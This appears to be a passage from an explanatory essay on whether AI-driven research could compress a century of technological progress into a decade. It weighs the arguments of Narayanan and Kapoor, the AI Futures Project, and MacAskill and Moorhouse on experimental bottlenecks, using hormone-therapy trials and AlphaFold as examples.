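Existing data about people also often can't show what causes what. For years, studies found less heart disease among women who took hormone therapy after menopause. In 2002, a randomised trial of more than 16,000 women found that a common form of the therapy slightly raised the risk. The women who took it in the earlier studies had chosen to do so, and they tended to be healthier to begin with. A cleverer analyst might have suspected this, but it took a trial to settle the question.

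Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the burden that experiments on people place on society to limit how fast AI can gain such knowledge. The AI Futures Project replies that some people have advanced social science mainly by reading history and dealing with others. It adds that a sufficiently efficient learner could draw conclusions from the few hundred million conversations ChatGPT has each day. But without experiments, data from those conversations has the same weakness as the early studies of hormone therapy.

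MacAskill and Moorhouse make the broadest case that such limits would not prevent rapid progress. They calculate that for AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over that period. In their conservative scenario it grows ten-million-fold, which would be enough for more than three centuries of progress if research required only thinking.

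They accept that experiments, equipment and physical labour would hold progress back. But they expect AI to reduce these needs by re-using old data, replacing some experiments with simulations, and putting the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most useful experiments. If experiments became the main constraint, companies would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories and eventually automate them. They estimate that AlphaFold predicted as many protein structures in one year as laboratories could have measured in 80. This estimate exaggerates the saving, because a prediction is less reliable than a measurement and AlphaFold had learned from decades of laboratory work.

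They also try a more pessimistic calculation, in which useful work for extra researchers gradually runs out because everyone is waiting for experiments. The annual growth of productivity, *g*, then depends only on the logarithm of research effort, *S*:

*g* = θ ln *S*

They choose the units of *S* so that ln *S* is about 1.33 today, when *g* is about 1.5%, so θ is about 0.011. Multiplying *S* by ten million raises ln *S* to about 17.5 and *g* to 19.6%, or 13 times today's rate. That is still only slightly more than a century's progress in a decade, and they acknowledge that this becomes uncertain once they also allow for ideas getting harder to find.

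Their claim is about average progress across all fields, so it doesn't require every field to speed up. They expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, and slower progress in particle physics and drug development. A century of progress in a decade could therefore include several centuries of progress in mathematics and only a few extra years of progress in medicine.
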